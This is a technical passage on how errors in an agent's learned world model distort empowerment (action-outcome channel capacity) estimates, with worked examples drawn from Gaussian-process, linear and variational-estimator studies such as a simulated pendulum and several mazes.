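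More actions give a model more chances to make such a mistake. If a model has an independent 1% chance of wrongly predicting a different outcome for each of 100 equivalent actions, it makes at least one such mistake 63% of the time, and when it does, it nearly always reports at least 1 bit. Mistakes in the other direction often have no effect. If 50 actions lead to one state and 50 to another, a model that assigns one action to the wrong group still gives 1 bit, because 49 other actions still lead to the state it missed. A model that sends that action to a third, imaginary state gives 1.585 bits. Missing an outcome lowers the estimate substantially only when few actions lead to that outcome.

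The maximisation also limits which estimators the agent can use. The Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger method estimates mutual information from continuous data more robustly, but it needs the joint distribution of actions and outcomes in advance. Salge and colleagues explain that an empowerment calculation keeps changing the action distribution in response to the estimates, so the estimates alter the data they are computed from. An agent that also compares many states and heads for the one with the highest estimate performs a second maximisation.

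### Errors that more data may not remove

Sampling error shrinks as the agent collects more data, but more data of the same kind does not remove errors that come from the form of the model or from how the agent collected its data.

A model that predicts only the most likely outcome of each action leaves out noise and treats the world as deterministic. Even if it identifies the most likely outcome correctly every time, it overestimates empowerment in the same way as the grid agent that assumes its controls are perfect.

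In a continuous world, leaving out noise makes the estimate meaningless. If an agent can choose any push between 0 and 1 and read the result with perfect precision, every push has a different result and capacity is infinite. *C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) notes that this makes empowerment infinite in every state, so it can't be used to compare states. A simulation with a finite set A of actions instead gives log₂|A| almost everywhere, because two computed positions nearly always differ in some decimal place.

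The usual remedy is to add noise to the model, which sets a noise floor, the minimum variance of its predicted outcomes. The empowerment estimate then depends on the floor the designer chooses. Suppose a robot can shift an object along a line, its choices spread the final position with a standard deviation of up to 1 cm, and the real noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. For Gaussian noise, capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²), where P is the variance the robot's choices produce and σ² is the variance of the noise. With the real noise, this gives 1.16 bits. If the model's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 cm instead, the estimate rises to 4.32 bits, and at 0.005 cm it rises to 7.64 bits. Each further tenfold reduction adds another 3.3 bits.

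A wrong noise floor doesn't necessarily change which states look best. Daubt and Redder observe that when the noise is small and the same everywhere, maximising capacity amounts to maximising how widely the agent can spread its outcomes. Lowering the floor then adds about the same amount to every state's estimate, so their order stays the same. The order can change if real noise differs between states but the model assumes the same floor for all of them, because slippery ground then looks as controllable as firm ground. If the agent has a finite list of actions, too low a floor can also erase the order. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* reports that too small a noise variance keeps the estimate close to its maximum at all times, while too large a variance blurs the effects of different actions together. The paper had no systematic method for choosing the variance, which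 was set for each task by trial and error.

If an agent's model leaves out walls, its empowerment estimate includes places the agent can't reach. A model of Klyubin and colleagues' maze without walls would give a five-step estimate of 5.93 bits in every cell, which is more than the true value anywhere in the maze.

Daubt and Redder's measure depends on detecting obstacles. Their program simulates many paths from the agent's current state, discards those that end in a collision, and takes the logarithm of the volume of space that remains reachable. When they trained a simulated drone with a reward that included this measure, it reached its goal in up to 99% of 100 test maps, compared with 82% for a drone trained on the ordinary reward. They did not test what happens when the collision check misses an obstacle. The formula implies that if an undetected obstacle blocks half of the volume the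 agent seems able to reach, the measure is 1 bit too high.

Leaving something out of the model can also lower the estimate. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box that the agent can see and push. Empowerment is higher near the box because the agent can choose the box's final position as well as its own. An agent whose model had no box in it would miss those extra options.

**Missing agents.** Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up. The agent controls one switch and another person controls the other. If the agent learns its model while the other person is away, its switch determines the state of the lamp, and it estimates its empowerment as 1 bit. If the other person then returns and flips their switch at random, out of sight, the lamp is on half the time whatever the agent does, and the agent's true empowerment is 0. More trials while the other person was away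 would not have revealed this. If the agent could see the other switch and counted its position as part of the outcome, its empowerment would be 1 bit again.

A model can also credit the agent with changes that only coincide with its actions. Suppose a lamp turns from red to green at noon every day, and the agent presses one button all morning and another all afternoon. The buttons do nothing, but in the agent's data they match the colours perfectly, so its estimated empowerment stays at 1 bit even after a thousand days. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues guarded against this error in their remailer experiment by randomising the order of their test inputs, so that changing network conditions would affect all of them alike.

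### How far an accurate model can still be off

An agent that knows its model is nearly right can bound the error. Total variation distance, a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's prediction is within ε of the truth by this measure.

Suppose we run the model and the world side by side with the same actions, matching their random draws as closely as possible. At each step, they separate with probability at most ε. The probability that they have separated after n steps is therefore at most nε, so the model's n-step predictions are within δ = nε of the truth.

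The next step turns this into bits. If two distributions over k states are within δ of each other, their entropies differ by at most δ log₂(k − 1) + h(δ), where h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. Mutual information is one entropy minus another, and each can be wrong by this amount, so

|reported capacity − true capacity| ≤ 2 [δ log₂(k − 1) + h(δ)]

The bound holds for every way of choosing actions, and therefore also for the best one.

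The bound is loose. If a model is within 0.01 of the truth at every step in a world of 100 states, and the agent looks five steps ahead, then δ is 0.05 and the bound allows an error of 2 × (0.33 + 0.29), or about 1.2 bits. The best and worst cells in the maze of Klyubin and colleagues were only about 2 bits apart, so this bound would leave many comparisons between cells undecided.

The actual error is often much smaller than the bound. Suppose the agent can reach any of the 100 states in five steps, and the model treats every move as reliable, but 1% of moves land the agent in a random state. The model then overstates empowerment by about 0.6 bits, half of what the bound allows. The grid model that swaps opposite directions has an ε of 1, so the bound rules out nothing, even though the model's capacity is exactly right.

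Another option is to limit the ratio between each true probability and its estimate. *Calculating Probabilistic Anonymity from Sampled Data*, a longer version of the security work, derives bounds of this kind but warns that they quickly become too wide to be useful when any of the probabilities is small. Suppose the fitted capacity is 1 bit and every true probability lies between half and double its estimate. The paper's formula then puts the true capacity between −0.5 and 6 bits. The capacity of an agent with four actions is always between 0 and 2 bits, so these bounds don't narrow the range.

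### Reported, true and achieved information

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues introduce a third quantity, the achieved information, alongside the capacity of the model and the capacity of the world. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm produces an action distribution along with its capacity estimate. The achieved information is the mutual information that would result if the agent used that distribution in the real world.

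- **Reported capacity** is the mutual information in the model, with the distribution that is best for the model.
- **True capacity** is the mutual information in the world, with the distribution that is best for the world.
- **Achieved information** is the mutual information in the world, with the distribution that is best for the model.

Achieved information cannot exceed true capacity, because true capacity is the maximum over all action distributions, including the one that is optimal under the model. When sampling noise is the only error, the average reported capacity is at least the true capacity, so the true capacity lies between the average achieved information and the average reported capacity. With systematic errors, the reported capacity can be above or below the true value.

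The gap between an agent's true empowerment and the empowerment it achieves by relying on its model can be as large as the true empowerment. Suppose an agent has three buttons. Its model predicts that the first always lights a red lamp, the second always lights a green lamp, and the third lights either at random. The best distribution under this model presses the first two buttons equally often and never presses the third. But somebody has rewired the panel so that the first two buttons both light the red lamp and the third lights the green one. The agent's true empowerment is still 1 bit, and so is the model's estimate, but the agent achieves 0 bits with this distribution because the two buttons it presses now do the same thing.

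| Situation | Reported (bits) | True (bits) | Achieved (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, with opposite directions swapped in the model | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Controls work 85 times in 100, model assumes they always work | 2 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Corner of a room, model leaves out the walls | 2 | 1.585 | 1.5 |
| Ice, one trial of each action, four different outcomes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Three rewired buttons | 1 | 1 | 0 |

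Chatzikokolakis and colleagues prove that achieved information is zero only if true capacity is zero. The rewired buttons don't contradict this, because the proof concerns an algorithm that starts with equal weights and stops after a finite number of updates, when every action still has some weight. Each update halves the weight of the third button relative to the other two, so after 20 updates the achieved information is about a hundred-thousandth of a bit. An agent would need an enormous number of trials to distinguish that from zero.

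### When the agent also interprets outcomes with the wrong model

Achieved information measures what an ideal observer who knows the true channel could learn about the action from the outcome. But the agent has only its own model of the channel. Information theorists call this mismatched decoding, where a receiver interprets signals using the wrong description of the channel.

In the swapped grid, 2 bits pass from action to outcome, but the agent's model reverses left and right. If the agent sees that it has moved left, the model implies that it must have chosen "right". When the agent plans to go left, it therefore chooses "right" and goes right. A receiver that relies on this model recovers 0 bits, and the agent can't use its influence on purpose until it corrects the model.

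A simple score measures how much information the agent captures when it interprets outcomes with its own model. The score is the average, over real trials, of log₂ of a ratio. The numerator is the probability the model assigned to the observed outcome under the action the agent took. The denominator is the average probability the model assigned to that outcome over all actions, weighted by how often the agent chooses them. The score's expected value never exceeds the achieved information, and it equals the reported capacity if the model is correct and the agent chooses actions from the distribution that achieves capacity under the model.

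Suppose two buttons each light their expected lamp 90% of the time, but the model predicts 99%. The reported capacity is 0.92 bits, while the true capacity and the achieved information are both 0.53. The score is only 0.32 bits, because the model gives each failure a probability of just 1%. If the buttons worked only 80% of the time, the score would be −0.34 bits, and the agent would do better to ignore the lamps than to trust the model's probabilities. Overconfidence is less harmful if the agent only needs to know which button is more likely, since the answer is the same at 80%, 90% and 99%. Theories of mismatched decoding usually allow the receiver to rescale its confidence, and in this example rescaling recovers all of the achieved information.

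The agent can compute the score without knowing the true dynamics, as long as it does so from trials that it did not use to fit the model. On average, the score is then a lower bound on true empowerment, an idea that variational estimates also use. On the ice, an agent that has seen four different outcomes reports 2 bits, but three out of four new trials will produce an outcome that its table gave probability 0. One such trial makes the score minus infinity, so in practice the model has to keep a small probability for outcomes it has never seen.

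The new trials have to include the actions that the estimate relies on. In the example with 100 actions, the distribution that maximizes estimated empowerment gives probability one half to the action whose outcome the model gets wrong, so an agent that chose its actions from that distribution would probably discover the error within a few moves. But an empowerment-driven agent doesn't normally choose its actions that way, so it can keep reporting 1 bit of control because of a single action that it never takes.

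## Gaussian-process models

In a continuous world, an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so it can't learn by counting outcomes. It has to generalise from nearby experience and judge how far to trust the result. A Gaussian process is a learning method that does both by returning, for any input, a mean as its best prediction and a variance that grows with distance from the data. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Tobias Jung, Daniel Polani and Peter Stone used Gaussian processes as the forward model of an agent that starts with no knowledge of its dynamics and acts on its empowerment estimates while it learns.

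### What the variance measures

Before it has any data, a Gaussian process gives every input the same mean (usually zero) and the same variance. It assumes that nearby inputs have similar outputs, and a setting called the length scale determines what counts as nearby. Each observation changes the prediction most at the observed point and less further away.

Suppose an agent wants to predict how far one of its actions will move an object. Its prior variance for the average movement is 11, and each actual movement also has noise with a variance of 1. After a single observed movement y, the most common type of Gaussian process makes this prediction for a state d length scales away:

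mean = (11/12) × e^(−d²/2) × y

variance = 12 − (121/12) × e^(−d²)

At the observed state, the mean is 0.92y and the variance is 1.9. Two length scales away, the mean is 0.12y and the variance is 11.8, so the agent knows little more there than it did before the observation.

Once its hyperparameters are fixed, a Gaussian process's predictive variance doesn't depend on the observed outputs, so the model becomes more confident wherever it has data, even if those data contradict its assumptions. Jung and colleagues describe a case of this in a task whose cost is the same everywhere except in a tiny region around the goal. A Gaussian process trained on samples from outside that region would soon predict the same cost everywhere, with high confidence. A forward model could fail in the same way if a button worked only in one small area. After many presses elsewhere, the model would predict that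 the button does nothing anywhere, and the empowerment estimate would leave out a real option.

The agent also estimates the length scale, prior variance and noise variance from its data. It picks the values that make its observations most probable, then treats those values as certain. A Gaussian process therefore averages over possible functions but uses a single fitted value for each of these settings, so it is exposed to the errors of both averaged and fitted models.

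### From predictions to empowerment

Jung and colleagues give the agent a fixed list of actions, and the agent trains a separate Gaussian process for each combination of action and state coordinate. Their pendulum has five possible torques and two coordinates (angle and angular velocity), so it needs ten processes. Each process predicts the change in its coordinate and learns only from transitions in which the agent took the corresponding action. Because the prior mean is zero, an agent far from its data predicts that it will stay roughly where it is, with a large margin of error.

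For each action, the agent combines the predictions into one Gaussian distribution over next states and treats the errors in different coordinates as independent. To look several steps ahead, it feeds each prediction's mean back into the model as if it were the actual next state, and keeps only the last step's variance. With five torques and three steps, this produces 125 Gaussians, one for each action sequence.

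The agent then runs the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm on these Gaussians. The algorithm compares each sequence's distribution of outcomes with the weighted average of all the sequences' distributions. In a continuous space, this requires an integral with no exact solution, so the agent approximates it by Monte Carlo sampling. It draws 200 outcomes from a sequence's Gaussian, divides each outcome's probability density under that Gaussian by its density under the weighted average, and averages the logarithms of these ratios.

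Sampling also adds error. In a test with a simulated bicycle and an exact model, the agent started upright but tipping sideways at 20 degrees per second. It kept its balance when tipping to one side but fell when tipping to the other. With more samples, it could balance in both cases.

To choose an action, the agent predicts the mean next state for each possible action, computes its empowerment in that state, and takes the action that leads to the highest empowerment. This ignores the spread of possible next states. Jung and colleagues note that the simplification did not change their results.

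### How the variance changes the estimate

The earlier capacity formula for Gaussian noise, ½ log₂(1 + signal/noise), where signal and noise are variances, shows how these predictions distort the empowerment estimate. When the agent has a finite list of actions, the formula gives only an upper limit, but it still shows the direction and rough size of the errors. Suppose the true signal is 3 and the true noise is 1.

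| Noise variance in the model | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 |
| 3 (real noise plus 2 of model uncertainty) | 0.50 |
| 12 (real noise plus 11 of model uncertainty) | 0.16 |
| 0.1 (noise set too low) | 2.48 |

The table keeps the signal fixed at 3, but a Gaussian process also underestimates the signal when it has little data. Suppose the agent has tried each action once from the same state, and the observed movements had a variance of 3 across actions. With the earlier example's settings, the formula gives an empowerment estimate of 0.61 bits at that state, 0.08 bits one length scale away and 0.003 bits two length scales away. Far from the data, the model predicts nearly the same broad outcome for every action, so the estimate approaches zero whatever the true dynamics are. This is the loss from averaging over possible models, and here it depends on the distance to the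 nearest data.

Feeding only the mean forward has the opposite effect. It drops the variance from earlier steps, so the agent overestimates its empowerment. Suppose each step adds noise with a variance of 1 to an object's position, and the agent's pushes spread the final position with a variance of 3. After three steps the noise has a variance of 3, and capacity is 0.5 bits. The agent counts only the last step's noise and gets 1 bit. If the dynamics also multiply every deviation by 1.5 at each step, as happens when a balanced pole starts to fall, the noise variance after three steps is 1 + 2.25 + 5.06 = 8.31. If the pushes still contribute a final variance of 3, true capacity is only 0.22 bits, but the agent still gets 1 bit.

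Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to underestimate the variance, but consider the error negligible over three to five steps. They don't compare the method's results with the full calculation. Because the method uses only the variance of the last step, the agent assigns a small variance to a sequence that crosses unexplored states if the model predicts that it will end near familiar ones.

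Two actions that do the same thing can look different to an agent that trains a separate Gaussian process for each action. Suppose the agent has tried neither action near its current state. It predicts an average movement of zero for both, but the fitted hyperparameters give the first prediction a variance of 3 and the second a variance of 12. Its estimated empowerment is then about 0.13 bits, because a large movement suggests that it took the second action. Uneven experience has a similar effect. If many trials have reduced the first action's variance to 1 and the agent has never tried the second, whose variance is 12, the estimate is about 0.32 bits. The true value is 0 in both cases.

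Separate variances also don't show whether the errors for different actions are related. Suppose a steady wind of unknown strength shifts every movement by the same amount, and the agent's uncertainty about the wind has a variance of 11. The prediction for each action then has a variance of 12, so the empowerment estimate is 0.16 bits. This fairly measures how well the agent can control the object's final position with one push. But the agent may know exactly how the effects of its actions differ, because pushing right instead of left always moves the object the same distance further right.

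One trial of any action would reveal most of the wind's strength. A model that represented this shared cause would then reduce the variance to 1.9 for every action, and the estimate would rise to 0.68 bits. Separate processes treat the wind as a different unknown for each action, so the agent has to try them all. The agent also can't use their variances to distinguish a steady wind from turbulence that changes at every step.

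With plenty of data, a Gaussian process can have the opposite problem and predict too little noise. The pendulum simulation was deterministic, so a model that learned it well would predict almost no noise. Without a noise floor, the empowerment estimate would then be close to log₂ 125, or 6.97 bits, in nearly every state. When the dynamics were known, Jung and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.01 to each coordinate, and they kept the same parameters for the learning experiment.

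*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) shows how easily the noise level can change between studies. It applies the method to a cart that balances a pole and gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.01, citing Jung and colleagues, but their 0.01 was a variance, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.1. If the 2022 study did use a standard deviation of 0.01, the change could raise the empowerment estimate by up to 3.3 bits per coordinate, within the ceiling set by the number of action sequences. The 2022 agent predicted with exact dynamics, so all the noise in its estimate came from this setting.

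### The optimistic correction

Without a correction, an agent that maximises this estimate would tend to avoid unfamiliar states. Jung and colleagues therefore raise the score of uncertain actions. For each action ν, the agent computes the empowerment c of the predicted next state and replaces it with

c̃ = c + [(V − α) / (β − α)] × (log N_n − c)

V is the variance of the one-step prediction for that action, summed over the state's coordinates. α and β are the smallest and largest values V can take, which depend on the settings of the Gaussian processes. N_n is the number of action sequences, so log N_n is the highest empowerment the agent could have. The score is c at the lowest uncertainty and log N_n at the highest.

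For the pendulum, log₂ N_n is 6.97 bits. If an action leads to a state with a computed empowerment of 1 bit and its uncertainty is halfway between α and β, its score is 1 + 0.5 × 5.97 = 3.98 bits. The agent would choose this action over a familiar one with a score of 3.5.

The correction uses V, which measures the agent's uncertainty about its next step, but the low empowerment estimate comes from ignorance about what its actions would do after that step. If a familiar action leads reliably to the edge of the known region, V is small and the low estimate stays almost unchanged. In a smooth system with small steps, the two kinds of uncertainty usually rise together, so V is a reasonable substitute. Adding up the variances also makes the score depend on units. Measuring angular velocity in degrees per second instead of radians per second would multiply its variance by more than 3,000, and the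 sum would then hardly reflect uncertainty about an angle in radians.

V is the variance of the predicted outcome, so it includes both the agent's ignorance and noise. Whether the correction can separate unknown states from noisy ones therefore depends on how the noise varies. If the noise is the same for every action and in every state, α can account for it, and the bonus disappears as the agent learns.

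If the noise differs between actions, the bonus may never disappear. Suppose two levers have noise variances of 0.1 and 1, and the agent has tried both so often that it has almost nothing left to learn about them. With α = 0.1, β = 12 and a computed empowerment of 1 bit for both, the noisier lever keeps a bonus of 0.45 bits however often the agent pulls it.

A standard Gaussian process assumes the same noise variance everywhere, which causes another problem when noise differs between places. As the agent gathers data on a noisy patch, the bonus there correctly disappears. But if the patch is a small part of the data, the fitted noise variance mostly reflects the quieter surroundings. With a signal variance of 3 and a noise variance of 1 on the patch and 0.1 elsewhere, the agent could estimate its empowerment on the patch at nearly 2.48 bits, when the true value is 1. So the correction can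 separate ignorance from noise only when the noise is uniform. The experiment with the deterministic pendulum did not test this separation.

### The pendulum experiment

The pendulum is a pole attached to a motor that is too weak to lift it directly. The motor can apply up to 5 newton-metres of torque and gravity up to 9.8, so the agent has to swing the pole back and forth to build up energy. Given the exact dynamics and no goal, an agent maximising three-step empowerment swung the pole up and balanced it almost as directly as a controller that Jung and colleagues optimised for that purpose.

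In the learning experiment, the agent retrained its model after every 10 samples, and the pendulum returned to its hanging position every 500 steps. Jung and colleagues compared the agent with RMAX, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that also learns a model, divides the state space into a grid, and treats unvisited states as attractive. RMAX had an explicit goal, because it received a penalty of 1 for every step the pole was not almost upright and still.

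| Method | Episodes before behaviour became steady |
|---|---|
| Empowerment with Gaussian processes | 3 |
| RMAX, grid size 25 | 23 |
| RMAX, grid size 50 | 60 |
| RMAX, grid size 75 | 117 |
| RMAX, grid size 100 | 165 |

The empowerment agent reached the upright region after about 250 transitions, halfway through its first episode. RMAX needed more than ten times as many, even with the coarsest grid.

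The empowerment agent's final behaviour was somewhat worse than RMAX's by the cost measure. Jung and colleagues give the difference as "about 56 versus 78" but do not say which number belongs to which method. Their plot shows five steady-state values: −53.2, −56.9, −59.6, −63.8 and −78.3. These are costs, so −78.3 is the worst, and it must belong to the empowerment agent if that agent did worse than RMAX. If the values are costs per episode, the empowerment agent took about 16 seconds of simulated time to get the pole up and steady, compared with 11 to 13 seconds for RMAX. The higher cost is unsurprising, since the empowerment agent did not use the cost function.

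The comparison shows that the complete system learned quickly, but not how much of that speed was due to empowerment. Gaussian processes generalise between neighbouring states, while RMAX had to learn about each grid cell separately. RMAX also had to learn the cost function. Jung and colleagues used a grid for RMAX because a Gaussian process would have missed the small region where the cost changes. To isolate empowerment's contribution, they could have run the same Gaussian-process model with only an exploration bonus.

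They also report no run without the optimistic correction, so it is unclear whether the agent would have explored enough by maximising the uncorrected estimate. It may not have, since agents driven by empowerment alone explored poorly in *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), whether their world model was a table or a learned neural network. The pendulum experiment also measured behaviour, not the accuracy of the empowerment estimates. An agent can balance a pendulum with estimates that are wrong by several bits, as long as they rank its actions in a useful order.

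### The quasi-linear approximation

The Monte Carlo method is slow. Computing the empowerment of every pendulum state more than two steps ahead took days. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2012), in *Approximation of Empowerment in the Continuous Domain*, reduced this to less than a second by treating the dynamics around each state as linear:

S = TA + Z

Here A is the list of pushes over the next few steps, S is the resulting state, the matrix T describes the effect of each push on each coordinate, and Z is Gaussian noise. The method also needs a power limit P, which caps the average square of the pushes, because otherwise the agent could make them large enough to overcome any noise.

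The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix operation, splits this channel into independent directions. If the noise variance is 1 and direction i has gain σᵢ, the capacity is the sum of ½ log₂(1 + σᵢ²Pᵢ), where the powers Pᵢ add up to at most P. (Salge and colleagues print σᵢ without the square, but in a linear channel the variance of the output grows with the square of the gain.) A procedure called water-filling finds the best division of power. It gives all the power to the strongest direction until extra power would add as much capacity in the next one, and then shares the rest between them. If the squared gains are 4 and 1 and P is 0.75, all the power goes to the first direction and the capacity is 1 bit. If P is 2.75, the best division is 1.75 and 1, which gives 2 bits.

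The power limit P can change which state has higher empowerment. Suppose one state has squared gains of 4 and 0, and another has 2 and 2. At P = 0.75, their capacities are 1 and 0.81 bits, but at P = 2.75 they are 1.79 and 1.91 bits. An agent that misjudges its power limit could therefore prefer the wrong state even with an exact T. Salge and colleagues found such reversals in their pendulum. At higher power, the hanging position became a local peak of empowerment, and the pendulum stayed there.

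They also tested estimating T from data. For each state, they simulated 625 sequences of four pushes and fitted T by linear regression. When the sequences covered every combination of five evenly spaced push values, the map of empowerment over all states closely matched the one calculated from the equations. When they drew the same number of sequences at random, the map was noisy, and an agent that followed it left the hanging position but usually failed to stabilise the pole upright. This is direct evidence that errors in an estimated model can spoil empowerment-driven behaviour.

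The likely reason is that in a complete grid of combinations, the pushes at different steps are uncorrelated, so the regression can separate their effects. Among 625 random sequences, two pushes typically have an accidental correlation of about 0.04. This correlation is small, but the differences between states were also small. On one of the pendulum maps, the full scale ran only from 0.20 to 0.33 bits.

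A fitted regression model can show control that does not exist. If a push has no effect but the estimated gain is off by 0.5, the estimated empowerment under a power limit of 3 is ½ log₂(1 + 0.25 × 3), or 0.40 bits, when the true value is 0. A linear fit can also miss real control. Suppose pushing a lever in either direction raises it by the same amount, and not pushing leaves it down. The agent can choose between two outcomes, so it has 1 bit of empowerment, but the best straight line through these results is flat, so the estimate is 0. Salge and colleagues expected the method to have most trouble with collisions, where the effect of a push changes abruptly.

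The original method assumed the same noise in every state. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) removed this restriction by using samples around each state to estimate how pushes affect outcomes, including the noise. It also allows for correlations between errors in different coordinates, which Jung and colleagues ignored.

Treating correlated errors as independent can greatly distort the capacity estimate. Suppose two coordinates each have a noise variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, and a signal with a variance of 3 moves both in the same direction. The noise variance along the signal is then 1.9, and capacity is 0.68 bits. If the signal moves the coordinates in opposite directions, the noise variance along it is only 0.1, and capacity is 2.48 bits. A model that assumes independent errors gives 1 bit in both cases.

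Salge and colleagues tested the method with two simulated agents that could bump into each other. The first agent chose its actions to maximise its empowerment. When the second agent moved predictably in a straight line, the first often collided with it. When the second turned at random, the first mostly stayed away, because a possible collision made the outcomes of its own actions less predictable. The first agent would also avoid an agent whose habits it hadn't learned yet, which they distinguish from truly random behaviour.

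In that experiment, the first agent sampled from the real simulation, so it had no uncertainty about the dynamics themselves. Salge and colleagues suggested that a Gaussian process could supply the covariances instead, but did not try it. Their 2013 survey makes the same suggestion and leaves open which models best represent the parts of the dynamics that matter for empowerment. With a Gaussian process, the covariances would include the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics as well as noise, so the fast method would also give low empowerment estimates far from the data.

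Researchers still use the linear Gaussian approach. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) starts from it, and *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) keeps the linear channel but uses neural networks to learn its matrix from samples, including images.

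## Neural dynamics models and variational estimates

An image of 20 by 20 black-or-white pixels can take 2⁴⁰⁰ different values, so an agent that sees its world as such images can't list the outcomes of its actions in a table. Since 2015, researchers have instead trained neural networks to estimate empowerment, usually through a lower bound on the mutual information. But if a learned model simulates the outcomes, the estimate is a lower bound only on the capacity of the model, and it can be higher than objective empowerment.

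### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the outcome, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′)

The first term is easy to compute because the agent chooses how often to take each action. The second requires p(a | s, s′), the probability that the agent took action a given that it started in s and ended in s′. To calculate this exactly, the agent would have to compare how likely every possible action was to produce that outcome. Mohamed and Rezende, in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2015, avoid this by training a second network, q, to guess the action from the two states. Putting its guesses into the formula gives

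Î = H(A) + average of log₂ q(a | s, s′) ≤ I(A; S′)

The two sides differ by the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true probabilities to the guessed ones. KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is never negative and is zero only when they are the same.

This estimate matches the earlier score for an agent that interprets outcomes with its own model, because Bayes' rule turns a prediction of the outcome into a guess about the action. When each of the two buttons lights its expected lamp 90% of the time, a network that is 90% confident in its guesses recovers all 0.53 bits, one that is 99% confident recovers 0.32, and one that ignores the lamp recovers 0. The method then shifts the action distribution towards actions that the network can identify. If this search misses the best distribution, the estimate falls further below capacity.

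An agent could also train a network to predict the outcome from the action. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* explains why guessing the action is usually easier: in its grid world, only one action moves the agent between two given cells, but the central cell has four possible next states. Predicting outcomes also requires p(s′ | s), the overall distribution of outcomes when nobody knows the action. If the agent has to learn this distribution too, the estimate becomes

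mutual information − error in the predictions for each action + error in the overall prediction

where both errors are average KL divergences. The last term raises the estimate, so the result is no longer a lower bound. Suppose two buttons do nothing and a fair coin decides which of two lamps lights. If the agent has learned the right odds for each button but its separate overall prediction is 90% red, it gets 0.74 bits of empowerment when the true value is 0.

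*Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation* (2018) has a similar weakness. It trains a classifier to tell matched pairs of actions and outcomes from unmatched ones, and a learned forward model supplies the outcomes for the unmatched pairs. If the matched pairs contain real outcomes and the lamp is always red, but the model predicts red only half the time, the classifier can use the colour to tell real outcomes from simulated ones. The estimate could then reach 1 bit even though the buttons do nothing.

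### A lower bound on which capacity?

Suppose again that the buttons do nothing, but the agent has learned a model in which each button lights its own lamp 95% of the time. The agent trains the guessing network on outcomes simulated by that model, and the network assigns a probability of 0.8 to the button that matches the lit lamp.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| True capacity | 0 |
| Capacity of the learned model | 0.71 |
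| Estimate from simulated outcomes | 0.58 |
| Estimate from real outcomes, same network | −0.32 |

The estimate of 0.58 bits is a valid lower bound on the model's value of 0.71 bits, but the true value in the world is zero, so the estimate is 0.58 bits too high. The same network evaluated on real lamps gives −0.32 bits, which is a valid lower bound on the true value.

An estimate from simulated outcomes equals the true capacity, plus the model's error in capacity, minus the losses from imperfect guessing and from an imperfect action distribution. The model's error can be positive or negative. A better guessing network raises the estimate by reducing the first loss, so it can move the estimate further from the truth if the model overstates control.

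Using real transitions removes the model's error, but the agent still has to evaluate the network on transitions it did not use for training, as with the earlier score. It must also know how often it chose each action when it collected the data, since overstating H(A) directly raises the estimate. For states the agent has never visited, the network can only extrapolate, whatever the source of its training data.

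### What each method assumed about its model

Mohamed and Rezende estimated empowerment from real interaction, partly because they considered accurate generative models hard to learn. They tested the estimate in small mazes with at most 400 states, where they could also run the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The agent had five actions, looked five steps ahead and saw the maze as a 20 by 20 image. In a maze of two rooms, true empowerment ranged from about 1.5 to 3 nats, and the line that best fitted the estimates ran 0.083 nats (0.12 bits) below the true values. The fit had an R² of 0.90. (They also give a correlation of 1.00, but an R² of 0.90 implies about 0.95, so 1.00 is probably the slope of the line.)

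This is good evidence that the method works in small worlds with enough real data. However, an individual estimate may still not be a lower bound on the true empowerment, because the agent gets it from another network, fitted by least squares, whose output can be too high or too low.

In *Efficient Empowerment*, published the same year, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) proposed a forward model in which neural networks give the mean and variance of a Gaussian for each action. They replaced the variational bound with a second Gaussian that approximates the overall distribution of outcomes, which gives the KL divergence a simple formula. For a given variance, a Gaussian has more entropy than any other distribution, so this approximation can overstate the variety of outcomes. Suppose a motor can move a switch to −1 or +1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The agent has 1 bit of control,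 but the Gaussian formula gives 3.33 bits. Their only experiment, on a pendulum, used known dynamics, and they left learned models to future work.

Karl, Benbouzid and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, combined the variational bound with learned dynamics. They state as a key assumption that a high-quality model is available. The model must also be differentiable, so that the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted outcome. The pendulum dynamics were again known, but for three other tasks the agent learned a latent model, which compresses observations into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change.

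The first of these tasks had one ball in a box, and the ball learned to move to the centre, away from walls that would absorb its pushes. The second had four balls, each with 44 sensor readings compressed into 16 numbers. They kept away from the walls and bumped into each other less than balls that moved at random. In the third, a two-legged robot with 24 readings learned to balance. The learned models were therefore good enough to produce sensible behaviour, but these results don't measure how close the empowerment estimates were to the true values. Real observations keep correcting the trained agent's latent state as it acts, but they don't correct the empowerment values it learned from, which came from simulated transitions.

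*β-DVBF* (Das, Karl and colleagues, 2019) measured the prediction errors of several latent models of this kind on images of a pendulum. The best and worst models had nearly equal mean squared errors one step ahead (0.244 and 0.251), but their errors ten steps ahead were 0.630 and 0.930. The worst model had failed to learn the pendulum's angular velocity. The latent variable that best matched the velocity had a correlation of only 0.10 with it, compared with 0.97 in the best model. This matters for empowerment because a torque changes the pendulum's angle by first changing its velocity. A model that predicts images well one step ahead could therefore miss much of the agent's control, although the paper did not compute empowerment in this comparison.

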